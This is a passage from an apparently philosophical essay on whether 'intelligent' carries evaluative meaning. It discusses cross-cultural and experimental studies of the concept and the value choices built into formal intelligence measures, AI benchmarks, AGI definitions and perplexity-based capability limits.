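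The rule works less well for borderline abilities, where communities disagree. Curry reviews research on these differences. The Chewa people of Zambia regard obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. In the United States, white and Asian parents tend to emphasise analytical ability, while Latino parents tend to emphasise social competence. In the Kenyan village of Usenge, most children have parasitic illnesses, and many families value skill with herbal medicines more than formal schooling. Curry suggests that neighbours there might attribute a child's constant reading to her being a bit dull.

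An outsider who had learned the word "intelligent" from American parents would sometimes misapply it in Usenge. To correct these mistakes, the outsider would need to know which problems people there consider worth solving, but could learn this by asking them, without agreeing with their answers, as we would expect from Elstein and Hurka's account. McDowell could reply that a survey covers only the cases it asks about, and that applying the answers to a completely new feat requires understanding why the earlier ones mattered. He may be right, but it would not follow that the outsider has to share the villagers' values.

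One could also deny that these communities are all talking about intelligence. Hand defines being intelligent as having an aptitude for theory-intensive activities, which is a fairly neutral description. It might well cover knowledge of herbal medicine, but it does not seem to cover obedience. A defender of Hand's definition could say that the Chewa word means something else and that "intelligent" is a poor translation. Curry thinks it is a fair translation, because in every culture such words describe who is better at solving certain intellectual problems. If we said that every use that did not fit the definition expressed a different concept, no use could count against the definition, but it would tell us little about how people use the word.

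### The correlations among mental tests

Spearman's g, which summarises correlations among test scores, would refute shapelessness for "intelligent" only if it matched what the word covers, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The correlations may seem to be the kind of pattern that shapelessness rules out, because psychologists discovered them by research and someone who saw no point in mental ability could calculate them from a table of scores.

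In Usenge, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal remedies and their ability to apply it. The results did not correlate with a standard test of abstract reasoning, and they correlated negatively with a test of vocabulary in English, the language of the village's schools. If the villagers are right to call skilled young healers intelligent, some intelligent people will get unremarkable scores on such tests, though one study in one village does not show that g is unreal.

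The large rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century raises a similar doubt. James Flynn, after whom the trend is named, attributed it to changes in the problems that people regularly faced and thought worth solving. Curry infers that most people today would score higher than their grandparents without being more intelligent in every sense, since their grandparents had prepared for different problems.

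Another difficulty is that g describes differences between people. Correlations require scores from many test-takers, so we cannot use them to judge whether a single feat is intelligent or to classify the feats of a machine outside the sample. The correlations are a neutral and possibly important pattern within the subject of intelligence, but they do not replace the ordinary concept.

### Stipulating a new meaning

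AI researchers may reply that this debate doesn't affect them, because they can define "intelligence" as Bostrom does, or as a score on a formula, without claiming that everyone else means the same thing. McDowell's argument does not count against them, because it concerns whether a neutral description could match a concept people already have, and a stipulated term does not have to match one.

Even the thinnest evaluative words, such as "good", can acquire technical meanings. Hare noted that in manuals on sewage disposal, "a good effluent" is a descriptive technical term. An engineer can test whether waste water meets the standard without admiring it, and nobody would object that the manual misuses the word.

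The reply works if people can apply the new definition without relying on the old concept, and if they draw only conclusions that follow from it. "Skill at the kind of thing intelligent people do" fails the first condition. Bostrom's account of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning meets it. But his 2014 definition of superintelligence mentions "domains of interest", which resembles Curry's "worth solving". Somebody has to decide which domains are of interest before anyone can apply the definition.

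The reply changes the subject when someone has asked about intelligence in the ordinary sense. If a mother asks whether her son is intelligent because she wants to know how well he copes with unfamiliar problems, his g score is relevant evidence but does not settle the question. Gatley proposes a more open replacement. Schools would measure competence, meaning what pupils can do at a particular time, and would not present the results as measures of intelligence.

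A stipulated definition can also keep the prestige of the word it redefines. In 1938 Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional force largely intact. If people admire anyone who is "cultured", a critic can redirect that admiration toward imaginative sensitivity by calling it true culture. A company that defines intelligence as performance on its own test, and then advertises the most intelligent machine in the world, benefits from the word's prestige in the same way.

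One way to check whether an argument relies on the evaluation in "intelligent" is to replace "intelligence" with its descriptive definition throughout. The orthogonality thesis is unaffected, because Bostrom had his own such definition in mind when he stated it. Suppose instead someone argues that we should let a machine decide how we live because it is more intelligent than we are. After the replacement, the argument is that we should let it decide because it is better at finding means to whatever goals it has, which is a good reason only if we already trust its goals.

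## How ordinary speakers connect intelligence with goodness

Philosophers who write about thick words usually rely on their own sense of how a sentence sounds. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have asked larger numbers of people, and their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that people value intelligence, that they expect intelligent agents to be good, and that they will not call a bad agent intelligent. Only the third would show that the concept of intelligence has moral content. The concept of a saint has moral content because a cruel person can't be one, but a cruel nurse is still a nurse, even though most people value nursing and expect nurses to be kind.

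### Taking back the praise

People seem to value mental ability. *Coding and Validation for Breadth and Desirability of 1,214 English Adjectives*, which draws on about 100 ratings of each word, lists "able", "creative" and "articulate" among the desirable traits. But people don't necessarily praise others for having a desirable trait. The undesirable traits include "sick" as well as "evil", and a doctor who calls a patient sick is not criticising anyone.

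A stricter test is whether speakers can use a word and then take back the praise or blame without contradicting themselves. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, analysed answers from 779 native English speakers. Some read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". They rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). Other participants read sentences that deny part of a word's meaning, such as one that calls something a couch but denies that it is furniture. Others read sentences that only take back a hint, as when someone says that Zoe ate some of the cookies and then adds, without contradiction, that she may have eaten them all.

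Contradiction ratings averaged 7.33 for the outright denials and about 3 for the withdrawn hints. The twelve thick words averaged 6.72 when the sentence was about a person's character, so taking back the evaluation sounded almost as contradictory as denying part of a word's meaning. Willemsen and Reuter think this favours the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. They add that some content outside a word's meaning may also be hard to take back, so the result does not refute every theory of the kind Väyrynen accepts, on which speakers convey the evaluation but it is not part of the word's meaning.

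Praise was easier to take back than blame. The negative words averaged 7.21 and the positive ones 6.22, with "cruel" at 7.88 and "honest" at 5.57. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) attributes this difference to what we expect of one another. We expect people to be honest, so "honest" may mean only that someone met the minimum standard. In one of the paper's experiments, participants thought a positive word gave little or no praise when the behaviour met expectations, and a good deal of praise when it exceeded them.

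All twelve words were ethical terms, and Willemsen and Reuter left words about thinking and knowledge for later studies. *An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) comes closer to "intelligent", because it gives "smart" as an example of a thick term. Using a cancellation task and an analysis of large collections of text, it found that a word's emotional tone and the words that appear around it both predict how easily speakers can take back its evaluation. A word's evaluation might therefore be hard to take back partly because people often hear the word in admiring contexts.

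The corpus study by Reuter and colleagues also provides indirect evidence. They counted how often "truly" and "really" come before each of 45 adjectives in a collection of American English, and combined the two frequencies into a score that averages 1 across the adjectives. Words with merely pleasant or unpleasant associations, such as "sunny", averaged 0.25, and moral thick words averaged 0.99. "Wise" scored 0.89 and "stupid" 1.63, so both behaved like evaluative words. "Intelligent" was not among the 45. We cannot infer that calling someone intelligent is praise just because calling someone stupid is an insult, since positive and negative words behaved differently in the cancellation experiments. The method also misclassified some words, counting "loud" as evaluative and "cruel" as not.

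To test "intelligent" directly, researchers could ask separate groups about two sentences:

- Amy is intelligent, but by that I am not saying something positive about Amy.
- Amy is intelligent, but by that I am not saying that Amy is a good person.

If speakers found it contradictory to call Amy intelligent and then deny praising her mind, but not to deny praising her morals, "intelligent" would praise the first without the second. Researchers would need to compare "intelligent" with "honest" and "good", because speakers can take back even the praise in "good" more easily than the blame in "bad". They would also need to compare it with a word such as "athletic", which people often use as praise although it may only describe. They should vary how impressive Amy's achievement is, since we may take "intelligent" as stronger praise when she has done more than we expected. They could also replace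 Amy with a machine.

### Expecting an intelligent machine to be good

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, studied what people infer when they learn that an agent is intelligent. They ran nine experiments with about 3,900 participants, most of them British, and registered their plans in advance.

In the five main studies, each participant read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In the simplest design, participants read that experts had tested the agent's intelligence and found it "extremely high" or "very low", and they had to assume the experts were right. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, on scales from 1 to 7. In other studies, the agent started with very low intelligence and became superhuman, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning.

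The last three studies divided morality into moral competence and moral motivation. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Participants were also told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

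| Study | Participants | What they read about | Effect of higher intelligence on expected morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | Experts' optimistic or pessimistic forecasts of AI's future intelligence | Increase |
| Pilot B | 374 | An AI with high or low intelligence, judged by its performance in vaccine research | Increase |
| Pilot C | 362 | A language model like current ones, before and after a breakthrough | Increase |
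| Pilot D | 332 | The same, but with an autonomous agent | Increase |
| 1a | 695 | Tom or OmegaAI, with a very high or very low level of intelligence or morality | Increase (ηp² = 0.11) |
| 1b | 739 | Tom or OmegaAI, before and after a large gain in intelligence or morality | Increase, 0.89 points larger for OmegaAI |
| 2a | 353 | Tom or OmegaAI, with high or low ability to reach goals | Competence: ηp² = 0.50. Motivation: ηp² = 0.16 |
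| 2b | 362 | Tom or OmegaAI, before and after a large gain in that ability | Competence: about 2.4 points. Motivation: d = 1.07 for OmegaAI, 0.56 for Tom |
| 3 | 365 | The same gain, with direct questions about what it would change | Competence: d = 1.25 for both. Motivation: d = 0.92 for OmegaAI, 0.89 for Tom |

The statistic ηp² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the difference in intelligence, after setting aside the experiment's other factors. The statistic d is the size of a change, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually consider a value of 0.8 or more large.

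Participants in all nine studies expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral. They expected the largest improvement in its understanding of morality, but they also expected it to care more about behaving well.

In Study 2b, the breakthrough also greatly increased trust in OmegaAI (d = 1.05) but hardly changed trust in Tom (d = 0.12). Its effect on how dangerous OmegaAI seemed varied across studies. Participants in Study 3 expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more dangerous (d = 0.46), while Study 2a found no clear effect and Study 2b found a very slight decrease. People may expect a smarter machine to mean well and still fear what it could do.

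Some of the effects have simpler explanations. An agent with very low intelligence may not notice that it is hurting anyone, so part of the increase in Studies 1b, 2b and 3 may come from the agent becoming able to notice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Pilots C and D began with an AI comparable to current models. In Pilot B, vaccine research gave participants another reason to think well of the more intelligent AI, as Myers and Everett acknowledge.

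Another possible explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. Myers and Everett argue that this effect cannot fully explain their results, partly because participants expected more change in competence than in motivation. It could still explain some of the results, since it need not improve people's impressions of every trait equally. Myers and Everett also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which people associated superhuman mental ability from brain-enhancing technology with immorality.

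### Whether expectations reveal meaning

The participants in Studies 2a, 2b and 3 were given a neutral definition of intelligence. If they followed it, they learned only that OmegaAI was good at reaching its goals, yet still inferred that it would care about fairness. That inference would have to come from their beliefs about agents, not from the meaning of "intelligence". They may think that clever people usually learn to behave well, or that whoever builds an advanced AI will take care to make it safe.

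But participants may not have followed the definition. The ordinary associations of "intelligent" could have influenced them, much as a persuasive definition keeps the emotional force of the word it redefines. Researchers could check by repeating the studies without the word "intelligent" and telling participants only that OmegaAI nearly always achieves its goals. If people still expected it to be kind, the word could not be the reason.

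Their expectation may be fairly accurate for existing systems. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI models agree more closely with human moral intuitions, which they attribute largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who noticed this pattern could reasonably expect the next model to behave well without thinking that good behaviour is part of what "intelligent" means. Bostrom could expect the same, since his thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

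### Describing an intelligent person

In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1980) asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours they associated with intelligence or the lack of it. Laypeople and experts on intelligence then rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person, and the researchers looked for groups of behaviours whose ratings rose and fell together.

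In *On Human Intelligence*, the lay ratings produced three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and having a social conscience, which suggests that ordinary Americans thought of an intelligent person as having some moral qualities. The experts' ratings also produced groups for verbal ability and problem solving, but their third group was practical intelligence.

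These methods show what people consider typical or ideal, which may be more than a word's meaning requires. Many people would list flying as a characteristic of birds but still count penguins as birds. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, asked laypeople and professors of art, business, philosophy and physics to list the behaviours of an "ideally intelligent, creative, or wise person". Someone picturing an ideal person may well include admirable qualities that an ordinary intelligent person could lack.

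Results also vary within a single culture. *On Human Intelligence* describes two studies of Chinese conceptions of intelligence. One found five factors, including intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement, while the other found only verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. The results may differ because the researchers sampled different groups, used different methods or worked at different times.

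The Chewa word *nzeru*, usually translated as "intelligence," comes closest to including a moral requirement. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Serpell asked Chewa adults in Zambia which children from their own village they would trust with a particular task, such as fetching help in an emergency, and why. He found that *nzeru* combines *chenjela*, or quickness of mind, with *tumikila*, the sense of responsibility that makes a child safe to send on an errand. In his account, a child who uses a quick mind selfishly does not have *nzeru* in the full sense.

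Part of this result may come from the method, because adults who have to choose a child for an important errand will mention reliability. But if Serpell's account is right, *nzeru* has some moral content. That wouldn't show that "intelligent" does too, and whether it does can seem to depend on how we translate the Chewa words. If we translate *nzeru* as "wisdom" and *chenjela* as "intelligence", Chewa and English speakers may largely agree, since many English speakers would also deny that a selfish schemer is wise.

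Researchers could choose between these translations by describing the same people to speakers of both languages. They might describe a brilliant swindler, a slow but dependable child and a healer who cheats her patients. "Intelligent" would be a good translation of whichever Chewa word speakers applied to the people English speakers called intelligent. This would be a better guide than a dictionary, but the answer would not always be clear, because speakers of the same language may disagree with each other.

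### Calling a bad agent intelligent

English speakers talk comfortably about evil geniuses and criminal masterminds, which suggests that "intelligent" does not require good aims. But Myers and Everett's findings seem to suggest the opposite. In Study 1a, participants who read only about the agent's morality rated highly moral agents as more intelligent than immoral ones (ηp² = 0.15). They also rated an immoral Tom as much less intelligent than an equally immoral OmegaAI (d = 0.71).

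However, giving a low rating is different from refusing to apply the word. Participants knew nothing about how well Tom reasoned, so they had to guess from his morals. The study also defined morality partly as an ability to make good decisions and as "knowing to do the right thing". By this definition, an agent very low in morality would lack some knowledge and skill as well as good intentions.

A better test would tell participants about both a person's abilities and his morals. Myers and Everett varied intelligence and morality separately, and suggest that a future study vary them together. Participants could read that Tom learns quickly, plans years ahead and solves problems no one else can, and that he uses these abilities to rob pensioners. The description would have to leave out the word "intelligent", because participants would be asked whether it applies to him.

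If most participants called Tom intelligent, good aims would not be part of the concept, even if people were surprised that such a man was intelligent. If they called him cunning but denied that he was intelligent, that would be evidence that the concept has moral content. The question should be whether he is intelligent, without the word "truly", which can bring in an ideal. Reuter and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who spends all his spare time fixing things and might be called a true mechanic, although he has never worked as one. Similarly, participants might deny that Tom was truly intelligent and still agree that he was intelligent.

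## Where value judgments enter formal definitions and benchmarks

Researchers can replace the word "intelligent" with a formula or a test score, whatever ordinary speakers mean by it. When an overall score covers many tasks, someone has to decide which tasks count and how much each one counts. If they decide by asking which tasks matter most, the value judgment moves from the word "intelligent" to the weights, even though the formula contains no praise and everyone who applies it correctly gets the same number.

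### Two agents and two environments

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure adds up the rewards an agent can expect in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze with a weight of 1/4 and a card game with a weight of 1/32. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game. Agent B can expect 0.5 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

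| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 1/4, card game 1/32 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.228 | 0.5/4 + 0.9/32 = 0.153 |
| Maze 1/32, card game 1/4 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 = 0.053 | 0.5/32 + 0.9/4 = 0.241 |

A is more intelligent with the original weights, but swapping the weights makes B more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed. A leads whenever the maze has more than twice the weight of the card game.

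Legg and Hutter calculate each environment's weight from the length of the shortest program that describes it, here two bits for the maze and five for the card game. But that length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for dealing cards, the card game could take two bits and the maze five. In theoretical work, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

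For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. A program can always begin with a translator from one language to another, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. A short translator adds little to a long program. But in Legg and Hutter's formula each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 100-bit translator could change that weight by a factor of up to 2^100.

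### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter later helped to show how much the choice can matter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved three results about AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the measure:

- If we keep the measure fixed and build AIXI with a different machine, AIXI's score can come as close as we like to the lowest score any agent could get.
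- If we keep AIXI fixed and change the machine behind the measure, AIXI's score can come as close as we like to 0, while the best possible score comes equally close to 1.
- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a machine on which it scores as close as we like to the maximum. This includes an agent that does nothing.

To bring AIXI's score close to 0, we can look up its first action and define an environment where that action leads to no reward ever again and any other first action leads to the highest reward forever. We give this environment a weight of 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A similar weighting can give an agent that does nothing close to the highest score any agent could get. In this case, the heavily weighted environment behaves normally for as long as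 the agent does nothing, and gives no reward after it does anything else.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their proofs show that bad reference machines exist, but not that a sensible machine would rank agents so strangely. They call the machines in their constructions unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine, but someone still has to choose the trusted machine.

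A subjective choice need not be a value judgment. A mathematician who picks a reference machine because it is easy to work with makes an arbitrary choice but does not claim that mazes matter more than card games. The choice becomes a value judgment if someone prefers a machine because it gives more weight to the tasks they care about. The proofs show that the mathematics alone does not determine the weights.

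### Chollet's value for each task

The AI researcher François Chollet wrote the value judgment into his formula openly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can "buy" any amount of skill at a particular task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. In simplified notation, his formula is:

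intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G/(P + E)]

The sum covers every curriculum C, or course of training, that brings the system up to the required skill. The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- ω is the value of reaching that level.
- p(C) is the probability of the curriculum.
- G is the difficulty of generalising, or how far a solution has to go beyond what was enough during training.
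- P is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start.
- E is the relevant new information it received during training.

Suppose two systems are certain to learn a task, with θ = 1, G = 0.5 and P = 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. Before we multiply by ω, the faster learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and the slower one scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If ω is 2, they score 2 and 1. If ω is 0, the task adds nothing to either system's score, so the faster learner gets no credit for its speed.

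Chollet says that these values define the "subjective frame of reference" of the measure. Someone who wants to evaluate human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to humans and no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. The values also convert scores between tasks, since a point in chess and a point in a video game are different units. No fact about the two games fixes the conversion rate. Chollet says it should reflect how much we value each skill.

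He defends the focus on humans against Legg and Hutter, who wanted a single absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised and that any measure needs a defined range of tasks. At present, he says, the tasks that matter to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess, so "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He does not present his definition of intelligence as the one true definition.

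A high ω can express how important it is to find out whether a system has a skill, without expressing approval of that skill. A government worried about biological weapons might assign a high ω to skill at designing viruses because it hopes that no system has it. So even when a measure explicitly includes values, a high score need not be praise, and it implies nothing about what the system wants.

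Putting such a formula into practice requires more choices. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract visual puzzles. To compare people and machines fairly, he restricts the puzzles to knowledge that humans seem to be born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. This rules out language. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

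### Choosing the tasks in a benchmark

Most benchmarks have no symbol for the value of a task, but their designers still have to choose tasks and combine the results. SuperGLUE, a once-popular test of how well systems understand English, averages the scores on eight tasks. Weighting the tasks equally is still a choice about how much each one counts. If the designers added a ninth task nearly identical to one of the eight, the ability those two tasks measure would account for 2/9 of the score instead of 1/8.

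Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that we cannot choose benchmark tasks without asking which abilities we want AI systems to have. They draw on work by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued that no benchmark can cover everything and that convenience seems to have guided the choice of tasks for SuperGLUE. This criticism partly undermines their view, because if the designers used whatever data was available, they made no judgment about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li can answer that the choice had ethical consequences anyway, and that the designers should have considered them. That answer concerns the designers' responsibilities and does not show that the score itself expresses a value.

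Computer vision shows how the choice of task can have consequences. Researchers made recognising objects the field's central task, although human vision involves much more. To test object recognition, someone has to draw up a list of labels. The labels are rarely contentious for cups and chairs, but they become so when a system has to label people in photographs as men or women.

Designers also have to decide what a good score should predict. They usually train a system on part of a dataset and test it on examples held out at random from the same dataset. A high score then shows that the system performs well on similar examples. How well it performs in other situations is a factual question, but someone has to choose which situations to test. A system that detects abusive language in American English may fail in Nigeria or India, and a benchmark will reveal this only if it includes examples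 from those countries.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe how benchmarks can shape the systems they measure. Researchers work on whatever does well on popular benchmarks, and companies then build hardware and software to suit it, which improves its performance further. Nobody knows how well other approaches, such as Bayesian models, would perform if they had received the same investment as neural networks. The scores can still be accurate, but a neural network's lead over a rival may partly reflect how much people have spent on it. Some researchers have suggested adjusting scores for computing budgets.

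"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) states the values behind its benchmark openly. It selects tasks for their importance to society, including the detection of toxic language, and measures several things besides accuracy. It describes its tasks and metrics as "complex and contested social constructs", lists what is missing, and plans revisions as technology and social concerns change. Reporting many separate results makes it harder to say which model is best, but lets readers who disagree with HELM's priorities look only at the results they care about.

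### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) involves the same kinds of choice. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, sorts the definitions by what they include.

Some definitions count only economic success. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. A more recent test is whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. None of these tests would give a machine credit for unpaid care of an elderly person.

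Definitions also differ over whether to require physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Morris and colleagues, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Definitions differ, too, over whether a machine must think like a human or only get human-like results.

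Morris and colleagues had a modest aim, a common language for comparing systems, but they also argued that the tasks used for comparison should reflect what people value beyond money, even if such tasks are harder to measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* reasonably takes this as a sign that a purely practical definition is hard to maintain. It is less convincing when it describes "privileging the mental over the physical" as a normative choice. A researcher may leave out physical tasks because she studies reasoning and her colleagues study robots, without thinking that reasoning is better. The choice matters more if a company or government uses her definition to decide what to build.

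*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", rather than using an economic standard. It scores AI systems on ten human abilities, each worth 10 points, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which builds on Carroll's taxonomy of mental abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

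| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten abilities equally "to prioritize breadth". That is a preference about what general intelligence should be, and someone else might care more about schoolwork. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the total and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 68 and GPT-4 would score 36.

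Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that scores 90% on speed and cannot store long-term memories still earns 9 points from the two. Reynolds doubts that a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent, however good it is at other things. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores using geometric means, which penalise unevenness. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. The paper avoids this by replacing zero with one millionth. From the ten scores in the table, GPT-5 then gets about 15%. With one hundredth instead, it would get about 39%.

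These disagreements are partly about facts. Reynolds may be claiming that a mind without long-term memory will fail at many things we expect of an intelligent adult, and researchers could test that. But they couldn't determine by experiment how many points out of 100 a mind should lose for those failures.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark's name can also imply more than its tasks support. Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures the property it is said to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report test results as if they were capabilities. If a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they say it can reason mathematically. But the model may have seen similar problems during training, or may fail when someone rewords them.

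*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how benchmarks in 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences dealt with construct validity. It concludes that the field needs better practices, and it provides a checklist for benchmark designers. It warns that weak links between tasks and what they are supposed to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims, wasted research and bad policy.

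Most of these problems are matters of fact. Researchers with different values can all reword the questions and check whether the scores drop. Values come in earlier, when someone defines the property being tested. "Can add two three-digit numbers" needs little discussion, but "intelligent" does. Designers of an intelligence test can follow a checklist that requires them to state their definition, but they still have to decide which definition to use.

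### Perplexity as a measure of capability

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text and seems to avoid the choice of tasks. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two pieces that did come next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, the same as if each piece had been one of four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

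In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, learning to predict an enormous amount of text. He proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data.

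Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. It does not reflect later reinforcement learning, when the model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of the figures Kaplan published, including scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities:

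| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a lower capability score. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Kaplan also objected that developers could shift the number by changing the training or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The last worry resembles Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's point that benchmarks influence what researchers build. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of how easily someone could manipulate the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains Z, because it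 gives that letter a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress perplexity does not capture, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress would continue even if perplexity stayed the same. Ivanov does not know whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

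Someone still has to choose the text on which perplexity is measured. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.7 on code and 2.6 on Swahili news, and another has 0.8 and 2.2. On an equal mixture of the two, the second model is better, with an average loss of 1.5 against 1.65, even though it is worse on code. The proportions of the mixture work like the weights of the maze and the card game. A large collection of text always combines many kinds of language, and a model that predicts one kind well may not predict the others well. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built around this problem.

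The choice of text for testing a model's predictions can reflect both technical considerations and values. OpenAI's private code has a technical advantage, since a model can't have memorised it. A company might also choose code because it fears AI systems that can speed up AI research, which involves a lot of programming. That fear expresses a value, but whether predicting code is a good warning sign of the ability to speed up research is a factual question. Someone who wanted to know whether AI will be useful to people in Tanzania would have a good reason to choose Swahili text.

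The choice of mixture may not matter much in practice. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's figures could mislead, because recent models have trained more heavily on code. Ivanov measured perplexity on three mixtures, of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, and found that the results correlated strongly and that switching mixtures hardly changed the estimate of progress. Single datasets did not always correlate as strongly, so the finding is less reassuring for any particular language or subject than for broad mixtures.

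Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the measure as one of several, but noted that by this standard OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most people who used both would have said the newer model was far more capable. Whether to use a measure that shows little progress or one that shows a great deal depends on what we want it for. Loss may better predict how much a new training run will achieve, while an index of finished models' abilities may be more useful for deciding whether to release one.

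### When the weights make no difference

Defenders of technical measures can grant all this and reply, as Risjord and colleagues did about hypersegregation, that a weighted score is still a fact. Once we fix the weights at 1/4 and 1/32, agent A scores 0.228, and even people who care only about card games have to accept that. This is correct, but it shows only that A scores higher than B with these weights. The claim that A is more intelligent than B needs further support, because it mentions no weights.

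The shorter statement would also be justified if every reasonable set of weights gave the same ranking, as sometimes happens. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on seven abilities and ties on the other three, so its weighted average is higher unless all the weight goes to the three ties.

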